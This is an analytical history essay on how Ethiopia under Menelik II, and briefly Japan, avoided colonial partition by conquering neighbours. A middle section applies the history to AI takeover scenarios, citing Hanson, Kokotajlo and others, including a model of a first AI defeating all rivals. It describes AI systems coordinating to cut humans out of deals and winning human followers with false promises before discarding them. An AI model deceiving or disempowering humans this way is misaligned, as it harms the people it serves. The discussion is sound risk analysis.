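# Escaping partition by conquering others: Ethiopia, Japan and the question of human allies of AI

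## What was partition, and how could conquest be a way out of it?

Between about 1880 and 1914 European powers took control of nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. Ethiopia and Japan were among the states they threatened but did not take, and both conquered weaker neighbours in the same period. Menelik II, emperor of Ethiopia from 1889, extended his rule to the south and east of the Ethiopian highlands. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook by Robert Strayer, compares the two as long-established independent states that each defeated a European power (Ethiopia beat Italy at Adwa in 1896, Japan beat Russia in 1905) and built an empire. Menelik nearly doubled his country's territory, so Ethiopia both resisted the European scramble for Africa and joined in it.

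It is unclear whether their conquests helped Ethiopia and Japan stay independent. Strayer offers other reasons for Ethiopia's survival. Mountains made invasion difficult, a long tradition of statehood gave the country a strong identity, and Italy had unified only in 1871 and had a weaker army than Britain, France or Germany. Menelik was also good at buying arms from competing Europeans. China, Persia, the Ottoman Empire and Thailand are on the same list of survivors, and none of them expanded in these years as Ethiopia and Japan did. Conquest was therefore not the only way to avoid partition, though it may have been one way.

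### What the threatened states faced

Partition is the division of a weaker country's land, or of control over it, among stronger powers. European governments did much of this on paper, in agreements with one another. *England in Africa*, an article from the time in the Black Republic of Letters collection, counts three partition treaties that Britain had already made, with Germany, France and Portugal. It says that Europeans had consulted the Africans concerned "as much as chickens are consulted about the sauce".

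Compensation is the practice of matching one great power's gain with gains for its rivals, usually taken from a weak state. In 1898, Germany forced China to lease it Jiaozhou Bay. Russia then obtained Port Arthur, and Britain demanded Weihaiwei for as long as Russia stayed there. France took a bay in the south. A weak state that gave way to one power could therefore expect demands from the others.

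A protectorate is a state that keeps its ruler but hands its foreign relations to a stronger power. Italy tried to make Ethiopia one through the 1889 Treaty of Wichale. Article XVII of the Italian text required Menelik to deal with other governments through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichale Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964) traces how Italy claimed a protectorate, Menelik refused its "protection", and the two countries fought at Adwa after diplomacy failed.

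In 1858 Japan signed unequal treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands. It lost no land, but it could no longer set its own import duties, and foreigners were exempt from Japanese courts, even for crimes committed in Japan.

### The Berlin Conference and effective occupation

The powers wrote down some of their rules for taking African land at a conference in Berlin, which ran from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, hosted it, and fourteen states took part. As the German Federal Foreign Office explains in *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, the conference set up a legal framework within which the powers could divide Africa with as little fighting among themselves as possible, but it drew no specific borders, contrary to what many people believe. The powers consulted no African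 representatives.

Two articles of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (text from "The World and Japan" Database) matter most here. Article 34 required any power that took land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade and transit. This second requirement, the rule of effective occupation, meant that a power could no longer expect its rivals to respect a claim made only by raising a flag.

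How far inland the rule reached is less clear. The German Federal Foreign Office says it required structures of authority throughout a claimed territory and drew colonial rule from the coast deep into the continent. But both articles cover only the coasts, and Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers often claimed land in the interior without showing any effective occupation. Italy applied the rules even more loosely against Ethiopia. In October 1889 its prime minister, Francesco Crispi, notified the signatories of Article XVII of the Wichale treaty, although Ethiopia was not on the coast. When they acknowledged the notice, Ethiopia became an Italian protectorate in Europe's view.

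The General Act also distinguished sovereign states, which could give or withhold consent, from "native tribes", which were placed under the signatories' guardianship. Article 6 bound the signatories to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to improve their moral and material condition. Article 1 extended free trade to the territory of an "independent Sovereign State" in the region east of the Congo basin only if that state approved, and Article 37 allowed other "Powers" to join the treaty. Guardianship did not necessarily protect people. The participants recognised King Leopold II of Belgium's private ownership of the Congo at a side event, and in the following years forced labour on his behalf killed Congolese people in enormous numbers. African and Asian rulers therefore had every reason to want their states recognised as sovereign.

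### Four ways in which conquest might protect a state

Conquest might give a ruler the means of defence. New subjects pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and new land yields goods that the ruler can exchange for rifles. To confirm this, a historian would need records showing that revenue or recruits from the conquered land reached the army that faced the imperial power early enough to make a difference. Evidence that garrisons cost more than the land returned, or that the money for defence came from elsewhere, would count against it. Ethiopia's money may have come from elsewhere, since Strayer reports that Menelik raised a special tax for guns and ammunition before Adwa and had earlier ceded land in the north to Italy in return for money and military supplies.

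Conquered land can also serve as a buffer that an invader has to cross before reaching the conqueror's original territory. An attack that stalled in the buffer, or enemy plans that gave up an attack because of it, would be evidence that it worked. A buffer does not help against an attack from a different side. It can also make things worse if the new frontier touches a stronger neighbour and the state then wants another buffer to protect the first. Menelik expanded to the south and east, but Italy invaded Ethiopia from Eritrea, in the north, so a buffer cannot explain the victory at Adwa.

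A third reason for taking land is to keep a rival from taking it. Under rules that favored whoever had claimed and occupied a place, a neighboring region that looked empty was a danger. Menelik's letter of April 1891 to the heads of European states sets out Ethiopia's boundaries place by place, starting from the Italian frontier at Arafale on the sea. Such a claim protected Ethiopia only if some European power had real designs on the land and dropped them on finding Ethiopian troops there, instead of drawing a border across it anyway. The hardest question is what a rival would have done without the Ethiopian claim, and the best evidence is in the rival's own papers.

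Finally, conquest might raise a state's standing. Europeans saw a state with colonies as one of themselves, and might then make agreements with it rather than about it. If so, the powers should have changed their conduct after the conquest, such as by giving up treaty privileges or signing as equals, and their officials should have given the conquest as a reason. The theory fails if the concessions came first, or if something else led to them, such as legal reform or the defeat of a European army. Conquest could also lower a state's standing. Italy's foreign minister, Alberto Blanc, urged the powers to bar arms and ammunition from Ethiopia, and accused Menelik of opening regions to the slave trade after Europe had tried to end it there.

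Timing is a test of all four, because a conquest cannot explain a victory that came before it. Strayer writes that Ethiopia and Japan "went on to" build empires after their victories. But Menelik had taken the city of Harar in 1887, nine years before Adwa, and Japan had held Taiwan for a decade before it beat Russia, so the order of events has to be worked out for each conquest.

### Independent conquerors and junior partners

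An independent conqueror is a threatened party that conquers with its own forces and keeps control of what it takes. Ethiopia and Japan were both independent conquerors. Such a state may overreach, face revolts, or come into conflict with a great power that wants the same land, but it still has its own army, which it can use to fight or bargain.

A junior partner helps a stronger conqueror and depends on it for reward and safety. In 1521 the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. Daniel Kokotajlo recounts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a promise is hard to trust because the stronger side will later have reason and power to break it. An independent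 conqueror can face this problem in its treaties, but a junior partner's survival depends on the stronger side keeping its promises.

### Where the AI question comes from

The same history has come up in arguments about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some writers hope that if there were many superintelligences, a balance of power or a common law among them would also protect humans. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compares humans in that world to retirees choosing a country. With few skills to offer, they would mainly want neighbours who respected property. Hanson argues that if the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

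The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use a numerical example to argue for having many superintelligences rather than one. If each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of sharing human values and a single one wins out, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If there are a great many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might join a coalition, as small states do in international relations. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, likewise expects coalitions of AI systems to check any system that tried to dominate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites human history, in which concentrated power has gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide.

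Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humans could die as bystanders in a war between AI systems. They also show that a balance might never form. In their model the first system defeats all others whenever AT < LT + DT, where AT is the time it needs to prepare an attack, DT is the time a second system needs to prepare a defence, and LT is how far the second lags behind the first. With an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The appeal to small states also has a gap. Belgium and Denmark had seats at Berlin but no African state did, which suggests that African states lacked influence there because they were outside the circle, not because they were small.

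*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post that quotes Hanson, raises another objection to this hope. AI systems might settle their differences by merging, each giving up its own goals for a compromise, and they would then not need laws that humans could share. Kokotajlo agreed in a comment and added historical analogies. He wrote that it must have been strange to the nations Europeans colonised that the Europeans fought each other constantly and yet divided up Africa, Asia and the Americas more or less peacefully. He imagined a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who promised that the tribe would benefit from whatever laws kept the peace in Europe, and that the European balance of power would protect it too if it only got itself recognised as a nation and entered into treaties. Such a prophet, he wrote, "would have been disastrously wrong".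 Kokotajlo expected that AI systems, which might have different designs, goals and owners and might even fight one another, would still find a way to cut humans out of whatever deal they reached, as European powers so often did to their native allies.

The Berlin treaty fits this description closely. In Article 12 the signatories promised to try mediation before going to war over the Congo region, but they made no such promise to the people who lived there. The signatories fought each other in East Africa from 1914, but by then they had finished dividing the continent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the same lesson from conflicts between human groups, that bargains rest on a balance of power and great imbalances have usually gone badly for the weaker side. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that even without a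 balance of power, a superintelligence would hold back from taking everything if humans could flee, because their flight would reduce what it could take later. That protection weakens when people have nowhere to go.

Kokotajlo's analogy is weakest on whether AI systems would combine. Other readers of the post pointed out that a program able to copy itself anywhere might easily break an agreement and escape punishment. When Kokotajlo repeated his comment three years later, a critic objected that people build AI systems and that each one starts out serving somebody. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people hire Europeans from 1500 onwards but forbid themselves to understand European technology. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the economy. He found it very hard to believe that the islanders would still be in charge.

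His tribe can either trust in the Europeans' rules or lose. Ethiopia and Japan found a third option, which was to conquer others themselves, but that takes an army that can stand up to the powers. People without that strength might still join the winners by helping an expanding AI system (one that gains resources and power for its own aims) against other people. Political scientists call this bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger side out of fear or for a share of the gains. Joining others against the stronger side is called balancing. The original comment does not discuss this choice beyond its remark about native allies. Kokotajlo touched on it in the later exchange, saying he expected rival AI systems to win human followers with false promises and dispose of them once the contest was over.

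An example from the discussion under the original post shows why even a sincere offer might be worth little. Suppose that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die and let A win on nine of the faces. But if B won the roll, A could attack anyway, so agreeing to the roll would raise B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. B could instead surrender at once in return for a payment, but A, once in control, could take the payment back.

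## How did conquest in the south help Menelik keep Ethiopia independent?

Menelik made most of the conquests that could have helped him against Italy while he was still a regional king. He ruled Shewa, on the southeastern edge of the old Christian kingdom, from 1865 to 1889, and from 1878 he paid tribute to the emperor, Yohannes IV. Lozano Alonso (2023), in *La construcción imperial de la Etiopía contemporánea bajo Menelik II*, argues that Menelik used wealth from the conquered lands to buy the weapons with which he gained the imperial throne in 1889 and later defeated Italy. There is good evidence that he bought rifles with southern goods. It is much less clear how many of the rifles at Adwa he got this way, because Italy had also armed him for years and much of his army came from the north.

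### How southern goods became rifles

By the 1870s, rule over Ethiopia depended on firearms. In 1868 a British force landed on the Red Sea coast to free hostages held by Emperor Tewodros II. Kassa Mercha, the lord of Tigray in the far north, let it through in return for weapons. Three years later he used them to crush a rival and took the throne as Yohannes IV. Caulk (1972), in *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century*, concludes that in the last quarter of the century nobody could contend for national leadership without such guns, above all breech-loading rifles, which are loaded at the rear of the barrel and can be fired much faster than muskets.

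Ethiopia made very few guns. Local workshops turned out defective ones, and the factory that Yohannes set up in Tigray under European technicians never produced many. Rulers who wanted rifles had to import them, which required goods that merchants on the coast would accept. Lozano Alonso lists gold, musk, ivory, hides and coffee among the new exports that southern conquest brought to the Shewan treasury. Slaves were another export, and most of them left through the ports of Tadjoura, Zeila and Berbera for Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

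Dunn (1994) writes in *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa* that most peoples of the northeast African interior had used ivory, slaves and guns as currency since the 1860s. In the late 1880s, a Remington rolling block, a sturdy single-shot American rifle, cost two enslaved girls in the southern Sudan. A king who could collect ivory and captives as tribute could therefore send them by caravan to be traded for rifles.

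In outline, the cycle began when a Shewan army entered a district, took booty and imposed tribute. Caravans carried the ivory, gold and coffee towards the coast and came back with rifles and cartridges. Menelik and his governors issued these to their soldiers, who then marched against peoples further south, most of whom had few guns or none. The Arsi Oromo, who belong to Ethiopia's largest ethnic group, fought the Shewans with spears and arrows.

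The south also supported soldiers without cash payments. Menelik could not pay regular salaries because his state had little coin and few trained officials. His troops lived on plunder, and peasants had to feed and house them as they passed. From 1892, state granaries stocked through tithes and market taxes issued monthly rations. Veterans received tax-free land. In the conquered south, these land grants grew into the neftenya-gabbar system, under which soldier-settlers lived off the labour and produce of local farmers. Counting only rifles or silver therefore misses much of what the south contributed, which is one reason a single figure for southern revenue would mean little.

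Guns mattered less in the early campaigns than this account suggests. In 1882 Menelik fought the northern kingdom of Gojjam at Embabo for control of the southwest, and his cavalry won even though Gojjam had better firearms. Caulk cites western Oromo traditions that their mounted spearmen were still a fairly even match for Menelik's forces in the mid-1880s. Menelik's advantage in firepower probably became decisive only after that, as gun imports grew.

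Harar, a Muslim city-state in the east with old trading links to the coast, was the most important single gain for the arms trade. Egypt had occupied it from 1875 to 1885. Menelik defeated the emir's army at Chelenqo in January 1887, annexed the city and made his cousin Makonnen its governor. Harar was a major weapons market, and the French poet Arthur Rimbaud was among those who traded guns there. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, names Makonnen as a key figure in the search for other suppliers once Italy stopped selling. But Harar is inland, and European powers controlled the ports of Zeila and Massawa, as well as Djibouti, which France was then developing. Menelik's imports therefore still depended on the consent of at least one European power.

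### Which conquests came before Adwa?

Menelik's southern campaigns began with the Gurage, southwest of Shewa, in 1875 and 1876. In 1878 he submitted to Yohannes in an agreement that also divided the south, giving Menelik the Awash region and his rival in Gojjam the Gibe valley. The victory at Embabo opened the Gibe valley to Menelik. Between 1882 and 1886 his armies took most of the Oromo southwest, including Jimma and Illubabor, and met little resistance.

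The Arsi held out much longer, and Menelik had to intervene in person. Lozano Alonso places their defeat at the battle of Azule in September 1886. *Oromo institutions that united, inspired, and sustained Arsi Oromo's heroic resistance* (Hassen, 2025) dates the resistance from 1881 to 1892, which suggests that Shewan control remained incomplete for years after the battle.

Accounts differ on when Menelik conquered Wolaita, a kingdom in the southern highlands. Caulk dates the campaign to 1894 and cites J. G. Vanderheym, a French traveller who published a book in Paris in 1896 about an expedition with Menelik and twenty months in Ethiopia. That publication date makes a conquest after Adwa very unlikely, so 1894 is the better date.

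| Campaign | Date | Could it have helped at Adwa in March 1896? |
|---|---|---|
| Gurage | 1875–76 | Yes |
| Embabo, against Gojjam | 1882 | Yes, by opening the southwest |
| Oromo southwest, including Jimma | 1882–86 | Yes, through about a decade of tribute |
| Arsi | Main defeat in September 1886 | Yes, though resistance tied down troops |
| Harar | January 1887 | Yes, through trade, arms and soldiers |
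| Wolaita | 1894 | A little, mainly through booty |
| Kaffa | 1897 | No |
| Borana | 1897 | No |
| Northern shore of Lake Turkana | By 1900 | No |

The last three campaigns added a great deal of land but did not contribute to the victory, since Menelik turned to them only once Italy was no longer an immediate danger. Kaffa, a kingdom in the far southwest, resisted hard before his troops captured its ruler, Gaki Sherocho, and took him to Addis Ababa in silver chains. Further north along the western frontier, Menelik annexed Beni Shangul and Asosa around 1899, while Britain was destroying the Mahdists' Islamic state, which had governed Sudan since the 1880s.

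*Country Studies*, a series from the US Library of Congress, says that Menelik more than doubled the size of his domain, while Parker's *Menilik the Moderniser*, a short profile for Oxfam, says he tripled it. Much of the difference probably comes from how large they take the old kingdom to have been, since it had no mapped frontiers and the emperor did not always control its outer provinces.

### Who supplied the weapons?

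Italy was one of Menelik's main suppliers for most of the 1880s. Its officials wanted Yohannes's land and saw Menelik as an ally in Yohannes's rear. Dunn describes an 1881 understanding, negotiated by Count Pietro Antonelli, under which Menelik received 5,000 Remington rifles with ammunition. A Belgian firm had made the rifles for the Pope's army, and Italy had captured them when it took Rome in 1870. They fired a round that did not suit the Italian army, so it could easily spare them.

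Lozano Alonso reports a later bargain, from 1887, in which Italy promised Menelik 5,000 rifles if he stayed neutral in a war between Italy and Yohannes and did not use them against Italians. Italy also promised not to annex any Ethiopian territory. The two historians may be describing the same shipment, since they give the same figure, but Italy delivered enough rifles over the whole period to account for both.

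The best count comes from a list that Italian government officials drew up on 8 February 1896, three weeks before Adwa, of the arms they had helped Menelik obtain. As Caulk reports it, the list had about 34,000 guns: more than 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remingtons and 5,800 Vetterli rifles or carbines. It also had millions of cartridges and an occasional machine gun or field piece. Caulk warns that the records behind the list were very incomplete.

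French dealers were the other large source. Caulk calls their trade considerable but its extent obscure, and Weapons and Warfare also lists Russian and British suppliers. Many of the weapons were old, as European governments used Ethiopia to clear out obsolete stock and win favour with its leaders. Lozano Alonso says that at one stage Menelik had gathered 22,000 rifles, of which only 4,000 were modern. An essay on allAfrica says that in Shewa between 1866 and 1889, Menelik exploited the rivalry of European traders to secure guns, which it calls a "diplomacy of commerce".

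### The Treaty of Wuchale

Yohannes died in March 1889 after a battle with the Mahdists at Metemma, on the Sudanese border. Menelik claimed the throne, and within two months he signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale (also spelled Wichale). He wanted recognition and arms while Tigray still disputed his title, and Italy wanted land. The treaty let Italy keep a foothold on the edge of the northern highlands, from which it created the colony of Eritrea in 1890. The frontier was eventually set at the Mareb river, which divided Tigrinya speakers between two states.

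Conquering Harar also helped Menelik borrow from Italy, which he would later fight. An additional convention of October 1889 set the loan at four million lire and pledged as security the customs revenue of Harar, which he had conquered two years earlier.

The quarrel arose because the two texts of Article XVII differed. The Amharic text let Menelik communicate with European governments through Italy when convenient, but the Italian text required him to, which meant other governments could refuse to deal with him directly. Britain and France accepted the Italian reading. Russia was the only power to reject it, and its help stayed mostly diplomatic.

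In 1891 Britain agreed with Italy that Ethiopia lay within the Italian sphere of influence. According to Country Studies, Britain hoped this would stabilise the region against the Mahdists. Menelik repaid the loan in full and renounced the treaty in 1893.

By this time Menelik held Harar and most of the Oromo southwest. If conquest alone had raised Ethiopia's standing, Britain and France should have hesitated to accept the Italian claim, but there is no sign that they did.

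### The battle of Adwa

Italy first tried to divide its opponents. The government of Francesco Crispi encouraged the nobles of Tigray to rebel, and Mangesha Yohannes, the most prominent of them, cooperated for a time. The other nobles refused, and Mangesha returned to Menelik. In 1895 Italian troops crossed the Mareb and occupied Adigrat. Menelik then called the country to arms. Grosserhode's *Ethiopian Independence in the Imperial Age* reproduces a version of the call in which he accused the enemy of "digging in like a mole" and of coming to change the people's religion. He asked those who could not fight to pray.

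About 100,000 men marched north. On 7 December 1895 their vanguard overran an Italian detachment on the mountain of Amba Alagi. The Italians lost about 1,600 men, and 400 survivors escaped to the fort at Mekelle. Menelik besieged the fort but then let the garrison go, because he was having trouble feeding his own army and could not prolong the siege.

The Italian commander, General Oreste Baratieri, had about 20,000 soldiers and 52 guns. About 11,000 of the soldiers were askaris, Eritreans in Italian service. Baratieri believed that Menelik had about 50,000 well-armed men. According to Lozano Alonso, Menelik actually had close to 100,000, of whom 80,000 had rifles, and perhaps 25,000 women and servants carried supplies and cooked.

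On the night of 29 February 1896 Baratieri sent three columns forward, with a fourth behind them, over hills that were poorly drawn on his maps. Menelik's spies had discovered the plan, and his troops were waiting on the heights around Adwa. Some of the columns lost their way in the dark. By the end of 1 March the Ethiopians had destroyed the columns with crossfire and cavalry charges. The Italian side lost about 7,000 dead, 1,500 wounded and 3,000 prisoners, well over half the force. Between 4,000 and 6,000 Ethiopians were killed and about 8,000 were wounded.

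Ras Alula, a veteran general from Tigray (ras was a title close to duke), wanted to press on to the port of Massawa and drive the Italians out of the region. Menelik refused because his army was badly equipped to storm fortified positions, and defeating Italy again might have provoked it into sending a much larger expedition. He chose to negotiate while he had the advantage.

### How much of that army did the south pay for?

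A list of Ethiopian commanders that Lozano Alonso takes from the historian Haggai Erlich allows a rough estimate of how much of the army depended on the southern conquests. The list adds up to about 139,000 men, well above the usual total of 100,000, so only its proportions are useful. Tigray, Gojjam, Wallo and Yejju, all north of Shewa, sent about 50,000 men, or 36 percent. These men owed little to the conquests. Makonnen, the governor of Harar, brought 25,000 riflemen, or 18 percent, as many as Menelik himself led. Shewa and the south together supported the remaining 64,000 men, who served under Menelik, the empress Taytu and two other commanders.

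If the south paid for all of Makonnen's men and half of those 64,000, it supported about two-fifths of the army. The half is an assumption, because the list doesn't establish the proportion. A quarter would lower the southern share to about 30 percent, and three-quarters would raise it to a little over half. A share of between a third and a half is therefore plausible, but the numbers behind this estimate are uncertain.

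The rifle counts suggest that southern trade paid for a lower share of the arsenal. Yohannes had captured about 20,000 Remingtons when he destroyed two Egyptian armies at Gundet and Gura in 1875 and 1876, and Italy had helped Menelik get another 34,000 guns. Together these would equip two-thirds of the 80,000 riflemen at Adwa, even without French imports. Many of those guns must have worn out or ended up elsewhere by 1896, and Menelik may have bought some of the Italian ones with ivory and gold. He also raised the special tax for arms that Strayer mentions. Still, southern trade can't have paid for the whole arsenal.

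Ethiopia might have won without the south. Emperor Yohannes beat Egypt with an army armed mostly with spears and muskets. In 1887 Alula wiped out about 500 Italians at Dogali, and Yohannes then led 80,000 men against the Italian fort at Saati, where the garrison refused to meet him in the open. He had to turn back because the Mahdists had sacked the city of Gondar and he suspected that Menelik and the king of Gojjam were plotting against him. Menelik's growing strength in the south, and the Italian rifles that went with it, had made him a danger to Yohannes just as Yohannes was facing Italy. Conquest may therefore have weakened the country's defence in 1888 before it strengthened it in 1896.

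Rifles were not enough by themselves, either. The Mahdists captured nearly 10,000 Remingtons from an Egyptian army in 1883 and 15,000 more at Khartoum in 1885. Dunn considers the Mahdists better armed than any other African state except Ethiopia. But in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army with magazine rifles and machine guns crushed them at Omdurman. Menelik faced a smaller force, under a general who had misjudged the size of the Ethiopian army and did not know the ground.

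At most, the evidence shows that the south gave Menelik the means to become emperor and to bring a very large army north under one command. Regional rulers had their own armies and had often fought each other in earlier decades. Harar's trade and the southwest's tribute made Menelik harder to defy and gave him more to offer his followers.

### How conquest became recognised borders

Menelik had stated his claims well before Adwa. After Britain assigned Ethiopia to Italy's sphere in 1891, France encouraged him to set out the borders of his empire, and he did so in a circular letter that April. He also wrote that he hoped to restore Ethiopia's ancient frontiers as far as Khartoum and Lake Victoria, and that he would not be an "indifferent spectator" if distant powers meant to divide Africa.

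Menelik's troops had never held most of the land between Addis Ababa and Lake Victoria. The letter made an opening claim to negotiate from, as European governments were doing all over Africa. It had little immediate effect, and Britain and Italy kept to their agreement.

Menelik's soldiers strengthened his claims by building fortified camps, called ketema, across the conquered lands. They controlled the local population from these garrisons, and Lozano Alonso adds that the camps also showed the colonial powers that Ethiopia occupied the territory effectively. Menelik thus used the Berlin rule to support his claims.

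The colonial powers changed how they treated Ethiopia only after Adwa. In the Treaty of Addis Ababa, signed on 26 October 1896, Italy gave up the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's full independence. Italy kept Eritrea, and the two sides returned to the pre-war frontier until they could agree a final one. France had already reduced its territorial claims, hoping to build a railway from Djibouti to Addis Ababa, and it agreed a border in 1897. Italy, France and Britain began opening legations in the capital that year. By 1908 the colonial powers had recognised all of Ethiopia's borders except the one with Italian Somaliland.

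Menelik held most of the productive south by 1894, but the European powers still regarded Ethiopia as an Italian protectorate. Within fifteen months of beating an Italian army, he had treaties with Italy, France and Britain. The victory led the powers to deal with Ethiopia as a state, and the earlier conquests determined how much land it could ask them to recognise.

### The Anglo-Ethiopian treaty of 1897

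The British diplomat Rennell Rodd signed a treaty with Menelik in Addis Ababa on 14 May 1897. An Anglo-Egyptian army was advancing into Sudan, and Britain wanted to make sure that Ethiopia would not help the Mahdists. Menelik declared them his enemies and promised to stop arms from reaching them through his territory. Rodd and Makonnen settled the frontier with British Somaliland in notes that formed part of the treaty. (Lozano Alonso dates all of Ethiopia's borders with British colonies to between 1902 and 1907, which fits Sudan and Kenya, but the Somaliland line goes back to these notes.)

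The new line left Ethiopia with much of the Haud, a plateau where Somali herders graze their animals in the rainy season. In treaties of 1884 to 1886, several of the clans who used it had promised never to cede their land to anyone except the British government, and Britain had extended its protection to them and their territory. No clan took part in the 1897 negotiations.

The legal objection rests on those earlier treaties, in which the clans accepted British protection and promised not to give their land to others, but did not transfer it to Britain. Since Britain did not own the land, it had no right to give it away. By doing so, it also broke its promise to protect the people who lived there. After independence in 1960, Somali governments used this argument to claim that the 1897 treaty was invalid.

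Ethiopia held that the land was already its own, so Britain had recognised an existing frontier rather than ceded territory. It could also argue that a treaty between two states stands even if one of them has broken a promise to someone else. This second argument had force in the law of the time, which gave agreements between states more weight than agreements with "tribes", but it does not answer the charge that Britain betrayed the clans. The notes of 1897 offered the clans limited safeguards, a right to graze their animals on both sides of the line and a promise from Menelik to treat his new Somali subjects well. Britain administered the Haud again after the Second World War, but accepted the 1897 frontier in a 1954 agreement and handed the area back.

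Six years before this treaty, Britain had placed Ethiopia in Italy's sphere without asking Menelik. Recognition as a sovereign state then allowed Ethiopia to take part in partition itself, and in 1897 Menelik gained from an agreement about people who had no part in the negotiations.

### Was the expansion defensive?

Shewa was expanding long before any European power threatened it. Menelik's grandfather Sahle Selassie, who reigned from 1813 to 1847, already called himself king of Shewa and of the Oromo. In 1840 his kingdom had about 2.5 million people, only a million of them Orthodox Amhara. Menelik's campaign against the Gurage began a decade before Italy took Massawa. Rivalry within Ethiopia drove his next campaigns. He fought Gojjam for the southwest because both kingdoms wanted its wealth, which Menelik needed to challenge Yohannes.

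Egypt was expanding from the coast in the 1870s with modern rifles and foreign officers, and it took Harar in 1875, so foreign conquest was a real prospect when Menelik's southern campaigns began. But Yohannes, not Menelik, fought Egypt, and Menelik's earliest campaigns were in lands that Egypt did not hold.

Hunger was another motive. Drought and cattle disease struck the northern highlands between 1888 and 1892, and soldiers and peasants went south for food and land. Lozano Alonso gives an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 northerners who settled around Harar in those years. Menelik also spoke of recovering lost provinces, since Christian kings had ruled parts of the south before the sixteenth-century wars. Historians still argue about which of these reasons mattered most. *The Annole Monument and Negus Menelik's Expedition towards Arsi*, a review of the literature, criticizes scholars for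 using highly charged language and extreme narratives of conqueror and conquered.

The defensive reading fits the 1890s much better. By then Britain, France and Italy were setting colonial borders around Ethiopia, and any region without a recognised ruler was likely to be colonised. The circular letter and the rapid advance of 1897 to 1900 make sense as attempts to secure territory before the European powers did. Menelik took Beni Shangul just as the Mahdist state was falling, when Britain would otherwise have been the obvious power to take it over.

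The fate of the neighbouring lands suggests that Menelik kept European rivals out of the south by conquering it. Britain, Italy and France took everything that bordered it, from Sudan and Kenya to the Somali coast, so Kaffa and Borana would probably have become colonies too. But the highlands would not necessarily have fallen with them. The later conquests secured the outer territories for Ethiopia at a time when the highlands were already safe, at least for the time being.

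Menelik seems to have begun his conquests for wealth and for power within Ethiopia, and to have found later that they also helped him resist Europe. The rifles he had bought to outmatch other Ethiopian kings were just as effective against the Italians.

### The limits of recognition

Recognition lasted only as long as the powers had reasons to respect it. Menelik suffered a disabling stroke in May 1906, and that December Britain, France and Italy signed the Tripartite Treaty about his country. They declared that they wished to preserve the political status quo, and they also set down their own interests in Ethiopia. Britain's interest was Lake Tana and the headwaters of the Blue Nile, and France's was the land along the Djibouti railway. Italy wanted a territorial link between Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, which would run west of Addis Ababa and so through some of the land Menelik had conquered.

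Ethiopia was not a party to the treaty. Menelik thanked the three governments for telling him about it and replied that it could not bind him. He was right in law, but ten years after Adwa the powers had again made an agreement about Ethiopia without including it. They did not partition the country, and the treaty may even have delayed partition by giving each power a reason to hold the others back.

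Italy's next attack began with a dispute in the conquered southeast. Long stretches of the frontier with Italian Somaliland had never been marked on the ground. In December 1934 Ethiopian and Italian troops clashed at the wells of Walwal in the Ogaden, a Somali-inhabited region that Menelik's forces had entered in the 1890s. Benito Mussolini used the clash as a pretext, and on 3 October 1935 Italy invaded from Eritrea in the north and Somaliland in the south. Because of its southern conquests, Ethiopia had more territory to defend and had to fight on a second front.

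By then the gap in weapons was far wider than in 1896. Italy had aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia brought thousands of old Remingtons out of storage, the same type of rifle that Menelik had received from Italy half a century before. The League of Nations, which Ethiopia had joined in 1923, imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and Britain and France recognised the Italian conquest in 1938. Ethiopia regained its independence only in 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

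The Italian occupiers also exploited resentments left by Menelik's wars. Lozano Alonso describes how Italy took advantage of the alienation of many Oromo and Muslims from the empire and created a separate province, Galla-Sidamo, for much of the south. Italy never won their full support, because its racial laws also treated them as natives, with fewer rights than Italians.

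## Did taking Taiwan and Korea make Japan safer?

Historians must infer most of Menelik's reasons for expanding from his actions, but Japan's leaders wrote theirs down. From the 1870s they argued that Japan could not be safe if a strong, hostile country held Korea, and in 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, turned this into a general doctrine. By 1905 Japan had beaten China and Russia in wars over Korea and was safer from invasion than at any time since American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. The land it took may not have added much to that safety, and its position on the mainland later drew it into wars it could not win.

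### Yamagata's two lines

The Korean port of Pusan is about 60 kilometres from the Japanese island of Tsushima. In 1873 Japan's leaders argued over whether to send a punitive expedition to Korea, whose officials had refused to accept letters from the new government in Tokyo. Okubo Toshimichi led the opponents, who won. Tobe (2017), in *Japan's Prewar Security Strategy*, reports that Okubo afterwards compared Korea to a dam that protected Japan's field. The owner of the field might have to repair the dam from time to time, Okubo said, but did not need to own it. He added that Japan would have to act if the world situation changed.

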